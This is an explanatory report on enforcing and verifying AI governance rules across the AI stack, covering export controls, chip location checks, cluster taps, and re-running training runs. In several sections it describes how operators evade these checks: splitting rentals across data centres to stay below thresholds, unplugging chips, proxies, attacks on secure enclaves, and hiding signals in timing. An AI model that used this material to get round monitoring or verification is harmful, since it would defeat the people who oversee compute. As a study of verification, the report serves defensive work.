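# Where in the AI stack governance rules can be enforced and verified

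## The layers of an AI system and what it takes to enforce a rule at one

An AI system consists of several layers: the chips that do the arithmetic, the data and training that produce a model, the tests people run on it, the service that makes it available to customers, and the agents that use it to act, along with the records they keep. AI governance means setting rules for such systems and getting people to follow them, and any rule has to attach to some layer. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on the developer of a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers). That rule attaches to the work the chips did, while a rule that makes a company delete a user's stored conversations attaches to a different layer.

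Rules are often easier to write than to enforce. The EU threshold depends on figures that developers report themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey by a computer scientist at the University of Chester, found that none of the EU, the United States and Britain had set up an independent technical way to check such figures.

### One request, seven layers

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an AI agent to find out which customer has not paid and send a reminder. An agent is a model with tools and permission to take a series of actions towards a goal. Here the tools are the company's ledger and email.

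The request first reaches the layer of the agent's identity, which consists of the account it runs under, the credentials it presents to the email server, and the list of actions the company allows. Between them, the company and the agent's vendor hold all three. A credential is a string of characters, so a thief can copy it, but whoever issued it can cancel it. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), a proposal for designing computer systems around AI models, would require every tool to come with a declaration of its capabilities and side effects, and every use of a tool to be recorded in an auditable trace.

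Next the agent reads its memory, which in this field means notes the system saved from earlier sessions, such as "this customer prefers a phone call." The vendor usually keeps them in a database, though some customers store the notes themselves. Anyone with access can copy them, and deleting one copy does not delete the backups. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* calls for retention and deletion rules here, so that a password or card number does not stay in the notes indefinitely.

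The request and the notes then go to a service that runs the model, a step called inference. Inference is an event that nobody can copy, although an operator may be able to repeat it. Afterwards only the output and a log remain. The log belongs to whoever runs the service, which may be the model's developer, a cloud company reselling access, or a firm using its own machines. Commercial logs are already detailed. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a companion survey of rules for running models, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all meter each request in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

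Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do. They take place before the bookkeeper's request and leave behind test questions, transcripts and a report. Developers hold most of this material, and outside testers hold some. Copying a report does no harm, but leaked test questions lose their value because a developer can train a model on them. The report describes the version the testers had, which may not be the one now answering the bookkeeper.

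The service runs the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces and that determines what the model does. A copy works exactly as well as the original. The developer of a closed model and perhaps a few cloud partners hold the file. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall or patch the copies.

Those numbers came from data such as text, images, code and people's ratings of earlier answers. Websites, publishers, data vendors and developers all hold parts of it. Garrido-Merchán (2026) observes in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* that copying a dataset does not diminish it, but documenting it, hosting it and tracking its origins take continuing work. So the record of a dataset's origins may be harder to obtain than the dataset itself. *SoK* (2026), a review of research that combines AI with distributed ledgers, lists tracking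 a dataset's origins as one of the tasks of the data layer.

The bottom layer is compute, which consists of specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the calculations they perform. Cloud companies and the largest developers own most of the relevant chips. Chips cannot be copied digitally, so each one has to be made in a factory.

### Where the idea of layers comes from

The practice of dividing a technology into layers to decide where to regulate it came to AI from the internet. In *From Consumers to Users*, Benkler (2000) distinguished a physical layer of wires, cable and radio spectrum, a logical layer of software, and a content layer. He argued that regulators at every layer had to choose between a network that serves people who make and exchange things and one that serves audiences who choose from what they are offered. This choice arose in disputes over open access to cable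 broadband and in copyright law, which owners of films and music were using to restrict software.

Sabbah and Uziel (2026), in *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework*, applied the scheme to AI. Their infrastructure layer consists of chip makers and data centres, their logical layer of models and the software around them, and their social layer of applications. They see California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act as working mainly at the logical layer, and the EU's provisions on high-risk uses as working mainly at the social layer. They concede that agents and data span more than one layer.

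Sabbah and Uziel's three layers work for mapping institutions but are too coarse for enforcement. Model weights and the running service both fall into the logical layer, yet a company can switch off a service it runs but not a copy of the weights on someone else's disk. Sabbah and Uziel also point out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google each own data centres, host models and sell applications. This matters for verification because logs from the data centre and the model service are independent evidence only if different companies keep them.

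### What enforcing a rule involves

A lorry on a motorway is an everyday example of rule enforcement. The law sets a speed limit, and the lorry carries a recording device called a tachograph. Under EU rules (EUR-Lex, 2024), the tachograph has a motion sensor that signals speed or distance, and a unit with a clock, a data memory and slots for the driver's and co-driver's smart cards.

Recording the speed is monitoring, which means collecting evidence of what happened. Verification means showing that the evidence is true, which is necessary because a haulier could fit a doctored sensor. Approved workshops do this by inspecting, calibrating and sealing the tachograph. Enforcement means stopping or punishing a breach, here with a speed limiter that keeps the engine from pushing the lorry past a set speed, or with a fine. A tachograph only records speeding if nobody is fined for it, and fines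 fall mostly on honest drivers if the device isn't sealed.

People easily mistake monitoring for verification in AI. Several cloud companies log the region in which they handled a request. Ansari's *Beyond Training* notes that such a log shows where the service admitted and routed the request, but does not measure the physical location of the chip that processed it. A regulator who had banned processing abroad would therefore have a record of the region but no proof that it was accurate.

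Verification needs records that people cannot secretly change. A tamper-resistant record is hard to alter, while a tamper-evident record may be easy to alter but always shows that it has been. The tachograph seal is tamper-evident, since anyone with pliers can break it but the break is visible. *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014) allows people to break the seal for vehicle repairs, but a written statement of the date, time and reasons must then stay on board, so a broken seal with no statement is evidence of tampering. An approved fitter or workshop must also replace the seal within seven days, after a fresh check and calibration.

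In the hardware survey, Ansari argues for the same standard in AI chips. A state with a semiconductor laboratory can open a chip and edit its circuits, so Ansari abandons absolute protection and requires only that an attack leave marks inspectors can find. The International Atomic Energy Agency takes much the same approach to nuclear material. Tamper evidence has no effect until somebody checks for it, and little effect then if that person has no power to act.

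Three questions follow for any layer:

1. Can a regulator tie the rule to something definite there?
2. Can someone other than the operator (the party that runs the layer) tell whether the operator kept the rule?
3. Can several independent parties check, with no one of them able to change the record?

The first question is easy to answer for a chip with a serial number. It is harder for "the model", because a developer may refine a prototype for months or combine several models into one product, and the law then has to say where one model ends and the next begins. Figures that a company reports about itself fail on the second question.

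The third question is harder to satisfy than it looks. If only the regulator holds the log, and could rewrite it, the arrangement satisfies the second question but not the third. The tachograph does reasonably well, because the driver's card and the vehicle's unit both keep records, and the workshop that seals the device does not issue the fine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) groups similar methods into sets, each able to check an agreement from end to end on its own, so that using three sets gives inspectors three layers of redundancy. It calls these sets "layers" too, but they are layers of checking, unrelated to the seven above.

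### Five cryptographic tools

Hopes of checking AI systems without exposing trade secrets depend largely on five tools from cryptography and chip design, each of which proves only a narrow claim. In the earlier bookkeeper example, an auditor might want to know which model wrote the reminder.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes completely if any part of the file changes. If testers published the hash of the weights they examined, the auditor can compare it with the hash of the file on the server to check whether the two files are identical. The hash does not show whether the model is safe. If the hashes differ, the auditor also cannot tell from them whether the file on the server is a trivially edited copy or an unrelated model.

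A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. It proves that someone used the secret key to sign exactly this message, but not that the message is true or that the key wasn't stolen.

An attestation is a signed statement by hardware about which software or model it is running. The signing key belongs to the chip. Nvidia, for example, fuses keys into its H100, a widely used AI chip, during manufacture. An auditor therefore doesn't have to take the operator's word for what is running, but does have to trust the manufacturer. The attestation covers only the hardware that produced it.

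A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a sealed area of a chip that can produce attestations and whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to read or change. It could let a developer prove to a regulator that a particular safety test ran, without handing over the weights. This protection has failed before. Ansari lists repeated attacks on Intel's SGX, including Foreshadow and Plundervolt, and adds that TEE designers generally treat sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope.

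A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation was carried out correctly, without revealing its secret inputs. With one, the auditor could confirm that weights matching a known hash produced the reminder, without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker. The proof would not show whether the reminder was any good. Generating it also takes so much extra computation that Ansari's *Beyond Training* puts the method in a category roughly five to ten years from use.

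All five can establish facts about a computation that the operator submits for checking, but none reveals a second server that the operator never mentioned.

### Three kinds of operator

How much that gap matters depends on the operator. A cooperative operator follows the documented procedures, sends honest figures and accepts oversight. For such an operator, ordinary logs are mostly enough, and the checker is looking for mistakes.

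A commercially tempted operator would comply if compliance cost nothing. For example, the EU's 1998 tachograph regulation gives as one of its reasons that economic pressure and competition had led some road hauliers' drivers to break the rules on driving and rest times. An AI company under similar pressure might alter poorly protected chip software or rearrange its workloads so that they no longer look like the regulated kind. A check on such a company can be imperfect as long as it makes cheating more expensive than complying.

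A hostile state can run models in its own data centres, beyond the reach of any commercial platform, and can take chips apart in its own laboratories. Taking chips apart does not scale to thousands of them, and Ansari sees a more serious danger in a back door that someone inserts during design or manufacture and that spreads through a whole production run. The hardware survey also describes an intermediate case, in which well-funded groups without state backing could attack individual chips with commercially available equipment.

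A check that works on a commercial provider can be useless against a state that serves the model itself. *Beyond Training* rates twenty mechanisms for governing inference, and fifteen of them rest on technology that commercial providers already have in production. Against a state that serves its own model, it rates three of the twenty partial, seventeen inadequate and none adequate. These ratings are the judgements of one expert, Ansari, and not measurements. A second rater rescored the readiness of seven mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. The mechanisms do poorly against such a state because nearly all of them need the cooperation of whoever runs the platform, which is the state itself, and this problem does not depend on the exact scores.

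### Where to start

Specialists disagree about which layer to begin with. Some argue that chips are the easiest to govern, since authorities can detect, withhold and count them, and that checks on higher layers are worth little without checks on the hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) says that without hardware checks the other layers "rest on an unverifiable foundation", though it treats hardware as one line of defence among several. Others would begin near the user, with the running service, the agent's permissions and the logs, because people can check those now.

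Ansari's two surveys use the same four-point scale of readiness, and their findings partly support each school. Most of the tools near the user exist, but they become less effective once the operator leaves the commercial platforms. On the hardware side, inspectors can already visit data centres, but the devices that a treaty would need most, such as tamper-proof meters that count a chip's operations, remain in research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and a further four years to get them into wide enough use. The two schools therefore disagree partly about which operator to plan for, and how soon. A regulator dealing with companies that sell access in its own market can start at the top of the stack today, while two rival governments that want proof from each other have to start with the chips.

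## The case for starting with chips: who holds them and where they are

Researchers who would start with chips call their field compute governance, and Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and Haydn Belfield are among the best known. Ansari summarises their case as resting on three properties of chips that data, algorithms and trained models lack. Outsiders can detect large groups of chips, governments can keep chips from particular buyers, and anyone who knows how many chips a developer has can estimate how much training it could have done.

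### What makes chips easier to govern

Large training runs can be detected because they keep a building full of chips running hot for weeks. Nvidia's H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need up to 7 megawatts before cooling, and infrared cameras can detect the heat from an undeclared data centre. Small clusters are harder to spot. Ansari puts the training of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, at about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, which averages 150 kilowatts, roughly what 120 American homes use.

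A government can exclude a buyer by forbidding the sale of chips, and the buyer can't download a chip instead. This doesn't require the buyer's consent, so exclusion appeals most to people who worry about rivals that won't cooperate.

The third property follows from arithmetic, because training compute is roughly the number of chips times their speed times the hours they run. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 10,000 H100s perform 10^25 operations (FLOP) in about a month. A regulator who knows a company's chip count therefore knows which training runs are too large for it, without reading any of its code. The count gives only an upper limit, since the company may have used the chips for something else.

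Exclusion is practical because so few firms make the chips and the equipment used to produce them that a government with authority over one of these firms doesn't have to find every AI developer in the world. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States, make other essential tools. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's leading AI chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Nvidia, which designs the chips, takes 81 per cent of data-centre chip revenue, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Tom's Hardware's *America's AI chip rules keep changing* (2026).

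Belfield has called the American controls on chip sales to China the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime. He proposes to build on them with a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The controls' leverage depends on buyers having no other supplier. Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, told Tom's Hardware that countries that can't get American AI chips would have none at all, since China has none to spare. Chinese firms such as Huawei and Cambricon are trying to change that.

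### Thresholds and customer checks

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP uses the third property. A model above it counts as posing systemic risk unless the developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. If the model does count, the developer must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The threshold is an easy first filter to apply because a developer can work out a model's training compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. People disagree about whether a fixed threshold will stay meaningful as training gets cheaper.

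Many developers rent their chips, so a second kind of rule would require cloud companies to identify their customers, as banks already do under "know your customer" rules. The provider would establish the customer's identity, ultimate owners, key staff and stated purpose. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for American cloud companies to verify foreign customers, and for reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

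Ansari rates customer checks as achievable in the near term, since a single provider can run them with ordinary methods. The checks are weaker when a customer splits the work among several providers. Janet Egan and Heim have proposed that each provider add up a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, which providers can do without access to the customer's data or code. But a customer with four providers could stay below the warning level at all of them unless the providers compared records.

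### American export controls

The United States has used exclusion the most. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of sensitive goods, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the restrictions a year later. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) states that the aim is to limit China's ability to obtain technology for modernising its military.

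Each controlled product has a classification number. An exporter looks up the number, the destination and the buyer, and applies to BIS if the combination needs a licence. A company abroad that resells the chip to a third country must do the same. A legal advisory published by Mondaq (2026) puts the civil penalty at about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Criminal penalties run to 20 years in prison. A data centre outside the United States can also break the law by knowingly buying chips exported without a licence.

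US export controls on chips have changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and required licences worldwide. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from presumed refusal to case-by-case review for China. Chips can be withheld from buyers, but only if a government chooses to do so, and a company planning a data centre in Malaysia could not have predicted from one year to the next what the US would allow.

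Meanwhile, Chinese companies found they could rent chips in other countries instead of owning them. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as the controls on China tightened, partly because data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules, since the provider ships nothing to the user.

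### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS closed much of this route with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. (An interim final rule has legal force at once, while the public can still comment.) An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country on the D:5 list (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). That list covers countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The rule's text uses the term "Super Intelligence" chips because an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

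The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the most operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. It is nearly the same for 8-bit numbers, because the chip does about twice as many operations per second on them. Aggregate TPP is the sum across all the chips, so about 758 H100s reach the threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a similar figure from TechCrunch, about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

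The American threshold measures a cluster's peak computing speed, while the EU's measures total computation. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, 758 H100s would need almost 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The American rule therefore applies to clusters far smaller than the ones that train the largest models. A 758-chip cluster draws about half a megawatt, too little to distinguish it reliably from other industrial buildings, so BIS will have to rely on records.

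Those records start with the data centre's own customer checks. The exporter must obtain information about these checks, including whether people or companies from the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) interprets the rule to mean that the exporter is presumed to have known of the forbidden use if the data centre can't or won't answer. The law firm adds that splitting capacity among sites doesn't avoid the threshold if a network joins them into one pool. A Chinese company that rented 500 chips from each of several unconnected data centres would apparently stay below the threshold.

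The duty continues after delivery. A data centre that starts serving such customers later must get a licence itself. One that was already serving them has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get one. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. In the five countries, American-owned buyers need no licence if the exporter files monthly reports listing the parties, product, quantity and TPP. If exporters file honestly, BIS will build up a list of who holds which chips there. BIS also rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export control on model weights.

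Courts may have to decide how much of this BIS can do. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute. BIS now also maintains that its 2023 rule already covered some of these arrangements, such as when a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre's chips. It advises companies that had read the rule more narrowly to report themselves.

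### Checking where a chip is

An export licence for Malaysia does little if nobody can tell whether the chip stayed there. GPS is a poor check because its signals don't get through the walls of data centres and are easy to fake. The method with the most support measures how long a signal takes to travel to the chip and back. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025) explains the method, drawing on Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group. For example, a trusted "landmark" server in Singapore could time the reply from a chip licensed for a data centre in Malaysia.

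1. The server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its built-in secret key and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and stops the clock. Say 12 milliseconds have passed.
4. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. In 12 milliseconds the signal can have travelled at most 2,400 km out and back, so the chip is within 1,200 km of the server.

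Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a round trip over fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even by radio, at the full speed of light (300 km per millisecond), it would take more than 17. The 12-millisecond reply therefore rules out Shenzhen, but it doesn't establish where in the region the chip is. Timing replies to a second and third landmark would narrow the area.

Real signals take detours and wait in switches, and the chip needs time to sign. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the radius, so a chip in its permitted location may fail the test on a slow connection. A smuggler can make a chip look further away than it is, but not nearer, unless someone has extracted its key. This answers part of the objection in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025), which warns that operators can route location signals through proxy networks. A proxy in Malaysia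 could fool a check based on internet addresses, but it could not sign for a chip in Shenzhen, and forwarding the message there would take too long.

Hoefer's other warning, that operators can simply turn the signals off, is harder to answer. A chip sends no reply if it is in a crate, has broken down, is on a network with no outside connection, or has a new owner in China who has blocked the server. Regulators have to decide in advance how to treat a chip that doesn't reply. If they ignore missing replies, a smuggler only has to unplug the chip, but if they treat them as breaches, they will accuse every company that keeps spare chips in storage. A workable rule might give the operator a few days to show the chip to an inspector, which would require enough inspectors.

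A reply doesn't show what the chip is doing either, because an idle chip with power and a connection responds just as a busy one does. The chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. In Hoefer's example, a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks therefore help enforce the older controls on shipping chips, but enforcing the November rule depends on knowing the customer.

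The method is cheap compared with the trade it would police. Grunewald's institute estimated that updating the chips' built-in software might cost less than $1 million, and that the world would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Engineers have already demonstrated the method on H100s using ordinary rented cloud servers.

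### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia resisted compulsory tracking for most of 2025. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said there was no evidence that anyone had diverted AI chips. After Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's products, the company said its chips had no kill switches or back doors and argued against both. Transformer notes that delay-based checks need neither. Commercially, Nvidia worried that foreign customers would distrust any chip that reported to Washington and might eventually turn to Huawei. Industry groups told Congress that the proposed tracking was burdensome and asked for a feasibility study first.

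Nvidia has since built much of what it resisted. Its Fleet Intelligence software includes a program that data centres install on their own servers and a cloud service that collects the results. The program is open source, so outsiders can inspect it. NVIDIA (2026) describes the software mainly as a tool for monitoring temperature, power use and faults, though it also uses the chips' attestation features. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that Nvidia's tracking work has used signal delay to estimate where processors are. The software can't switch a chip off. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged it unlikely to stop smuggling while customers could refuse it.

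Nvidia then reduced that freedom. In November 2026 it reportedly began requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to enrol if they wanted official partner status, and on 30 November it announced that all "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install the software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* puts its coverage at more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the hundreds of thousands in Nvidia's own cloud fleet. Nvidia also promises physical inspections after delivery, but has disclosed no penalties for refusal.

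The arrangement gives American auditors something to check, but it depends entirely on Nvidia, which puts the keys in the chips, runs the service that stores the records and earns money from the sales under scrutiny. Several governments could run their own landmark servers, using the same keys but keeping separate records. These governments would still have to trust Nvidia's keys, but not its account of where the chips are.

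Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a version in the House of Representatives. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a location or inventory check on exported advanced chips, and would make chipmakers report credible signs of diversion. The original text allowed 180 days to implement this. Critics called that unrealistic because redesigning a chip takes two to three years, while supporters replied that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary keys.

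The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Senate put a companion version into its annual defence authorisation bill, alongside the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip sales to China, and the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. By mid-November the Trump administration had discussed the three measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to keep the measures in the final package, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 4 December, but Congress has passed a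 defence authorisation every year for half a century.

### How many chips get through

Estimates of smuggling range from millions of dollars to billions, largely because they measure different things. The non-profit C4ADS identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving along regional trade routes in transactions from 2022 to 2025. The same investigation linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American and Singaporean authorities are investigating over suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the purchases are not evidence that the chips went to China.

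A Financial Times investigation cited by Transformer found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* (2026), Senator Mike Rounds's office has pointed to reports of at least eight smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each, which would total at least $800 million. In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars. These cases may overlap, so adding the figures could count some chips twice, and none of them measures the share of China's AI chips that arrived illegally.

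The Financial Times figure is still large compared with the thresholds in the rules. At an assumed $40,000 a chip, $1 billion buys 25,000 chips, about 33 times the number that triggers the November rule. In a single cluster running at 40 per cent of peak, they could pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 12 days. Many smuggled chips probably end up scattered among small buyers, but Grunewald told Transformer that some shipments of 10,000 go straight into one data centre.

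According to Grunewald, a shell company in Malaysia or another third country usually imports the chips legally, relabels them, sends them on to China and disappears. A fine of twice the value of the deal doesn't deter a company that shuts down afterwards. BIS also has few staff to trace chips through so many intermediaries. A bill that the Senate passed in May 2026 would encourage insiders to come forward by paying whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that their information helps to collect.

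## The case for checking what chips are used for

A government that knows where 10,000 chips are and who owns them still can't tell whether they are being used to train a new model, answer customers' questions with an existing one or simulate the weather. Many possible rules depend on how chips are used. For example, a treaty might ban training runs above a certain size, or allow wide use of a powerful model only after it passes certain tests.

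Checks on use could also replace blunter rules. American export controls keep advanced chips out of whole countries, which blocks harmless projects along with military ones. If the United States could verify how buyers used the chips, it could allow more sales and still prevent the uses it fears. Mauricio Baker of RAND, an American think tank, and four co-authors make this argument in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Their working paper, which had not yet been formally peer reviewed, sets out a detailed plan for such checks, drawing on 18 expert interviews.

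### Four claims to verify

The plan starts with declarations. Every organisation that owns or uses thousands of high-end chips would declare, confidentially, which clusters it has and what it ran on them, including the weights, data and code. A checker would then have to verify four claims:

1. The declared runs happened as described.
2. Those runs complied with the rules.
3. The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
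4. No large clusters are missing from the declarations.

Each claim corresponds to a way of cheating. A developer could lie about a run, or describe it truthfully and hope nobody notices it broke a rule. It could also do an unreported run on a cluster the checker knows about, or build a secret cluster. A cheating developer will pick the method least likely to be caught, so the scheme catches cheating only about as often as its weakest check does. Small violations of several kinds can also add up to a large one, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each kind below the overall limit, perhaps at half.

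"Large-scale" here means thousands of high-end chips running for several months. This threshold spares universities and small companies from inspection, but most of the methods would miss someone running a few copies of a dangerous model.

### Six ways of checking

Baker and colleagues' plan has six layers of checking, three that use technology and three that rely on people.

One layer uses security features inside the AI chips. Secure boot, for example, lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could make the chip sign a certificate for every job, naming the model, code and data. No other method gives such a direct view of the computation. Securing these features is still an unsolved problem, because the operator holds the chips and manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable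 security technologies in 2024. If a flaw forced countries to replace 4 million H100s at $30,000 each, it would cost them $120 billion.

Network taps are devices on the cables between chips or servers. They would copy a random sample of the traffic, which a checker would compare with the declared work. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centres, and both sides could inspect the design. But the links between individual chips carry terabytes a second, so a tap that kept everything would quickly run out of storage. Links between servers are slower and easier to tap, but they carry less of the evidence. Nobody has yet worked out how to tell from the captured traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job.

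*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) proposes putting the taps at the cluster's outer boundary instead, with a device that would hash everything that enters or leaves. An auditor could later pick a hash and demand the original data, which would go to a secure facility for checking. A secret training run could still take place inside, but the operator couldn't send the results out through the tapped cables without leaving a hash of them. The device would also have to block subtler channels, such as messages hidden in the timing of signals. The paper estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

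Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as the power a chip draws. They could be simple and not interfere with the chip's work. A checker would use them to estimate how much computation a cluster did, then repeat parts of the declared runs to confirm that those runs account for the total. The difficulties are estimating computation from power readings and detecting faked declarations.

Whistleblower programmes could start much sooner. Large AI projects involve hundreds of people. The GPT-4 paper names 287 contributors, and the Gemini paper names 1,254. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send employees to an office that the checker secures. Since many employees would visit, a company couldn't tell who had reported something. Rewards have worked in American securities regulation, where the regulator paid whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. A government might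 still confine a secret project to a few loyal people.

Interviews could uncover information that employees intend to hide, because a group has to keep its story consistent under questioning. Inspectors in other fields already use interviews, but nobody knows how well a prepared group could lie. Better lie detectors would help, but governments could abuse them, so the working paper doesn't recommend developing them.

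National intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's cooperation, but their findings are hard for third countries to confirm, and their success against a well-guarded AI project is uncertain. All three methods that rely on people may weaken if AI takes over more of the engineering, since fewer people would know about each project.

Personnel methods also protect the technical ones. A state that wanted to sabotage its own chips' security features would need engineers to design the flaw and technicians to install it, and any of them might reveal it. Baker and colleagues conclude that personnel methods could offer some assurance with little preparation, but that operators will probably be able to evade the technical methods until research advances.

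Scher and Thiergart (2024) reached a similar view in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* after cataloguing a wide range of mechanisms, most of which needed years of research. They were more hopeful about inspectors, whose physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, for instance. Treaty proposals seem to follow the same pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight of them in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that seven included on-site inspectors, but only three included re-running declared workloads.

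### Repeating part of a training run

Re-running training is the main way to confirm that a declared training run happened. Yonadav Shavit proposed it as a tool for regulators in 2023, building on proof of learning, a technique that Jia and colleagues published in 2021. In Shavit's version, as Ansari describes it, software on the chips would save snapshots of the weights from time to time and record their hashes. Inspectors would then examine the logs from a sample of chips.

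Training normally starts with random weights. The system processes a batch of data, calculates how to change each weight to reduce its errors, changes them all slightly and moves on to the next batch. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Suppose a developer declares a run in which the checkpoints mark off 1,000 equal intervals:

1. Before training, the developer gives the checker hashes of the code, the starting weights and the data in the order the run will use it.
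2. During training, the developer sends the hash of each new checkpoint. It can no longer swap the checkpoint for another without the checker noticing.
3. After training, the checker picks 60 intervals at random.
4. For each one, the developer supplies the checkpoints at both ends and the data in between. The checker confirms the hashes, loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the later checkpoint.

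The checker repeats only 6 per cent of the original computation. If the developer faked 50 of the 1,000 intervals, the checker would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. But if the developer joined halves of two different runs, only one interval would be false, and the checker would have a 6 per cent chance of choosing it. To catch this, the checker can also test every interval in a way that needs little computation, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

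Even an honest developer's results may not match exactly. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant figures and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and does the same after adding the other 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. An AI chip splits its sums among thousands of small processing units, which can finish in a different order each time, and another type of chip may split the sums differently. The discrepancies are tiny at first, but they can grow because each training step builds on the last.

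The checker therefore has to set a tolerance for discrepancies that is loose enough for honest developers to pass but tight enough to limit cheating. Checking short intervals helps because the discrepancies have less time to grow. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying training, checks both short stretches of a run and the run as a whole. A few steps from a known starting point can be repeated with only rounding differences. Two complete runs from different random weights end in different but equally valid models, so the framework tests whether a whole run looks like a genuine product of the declared procedure.

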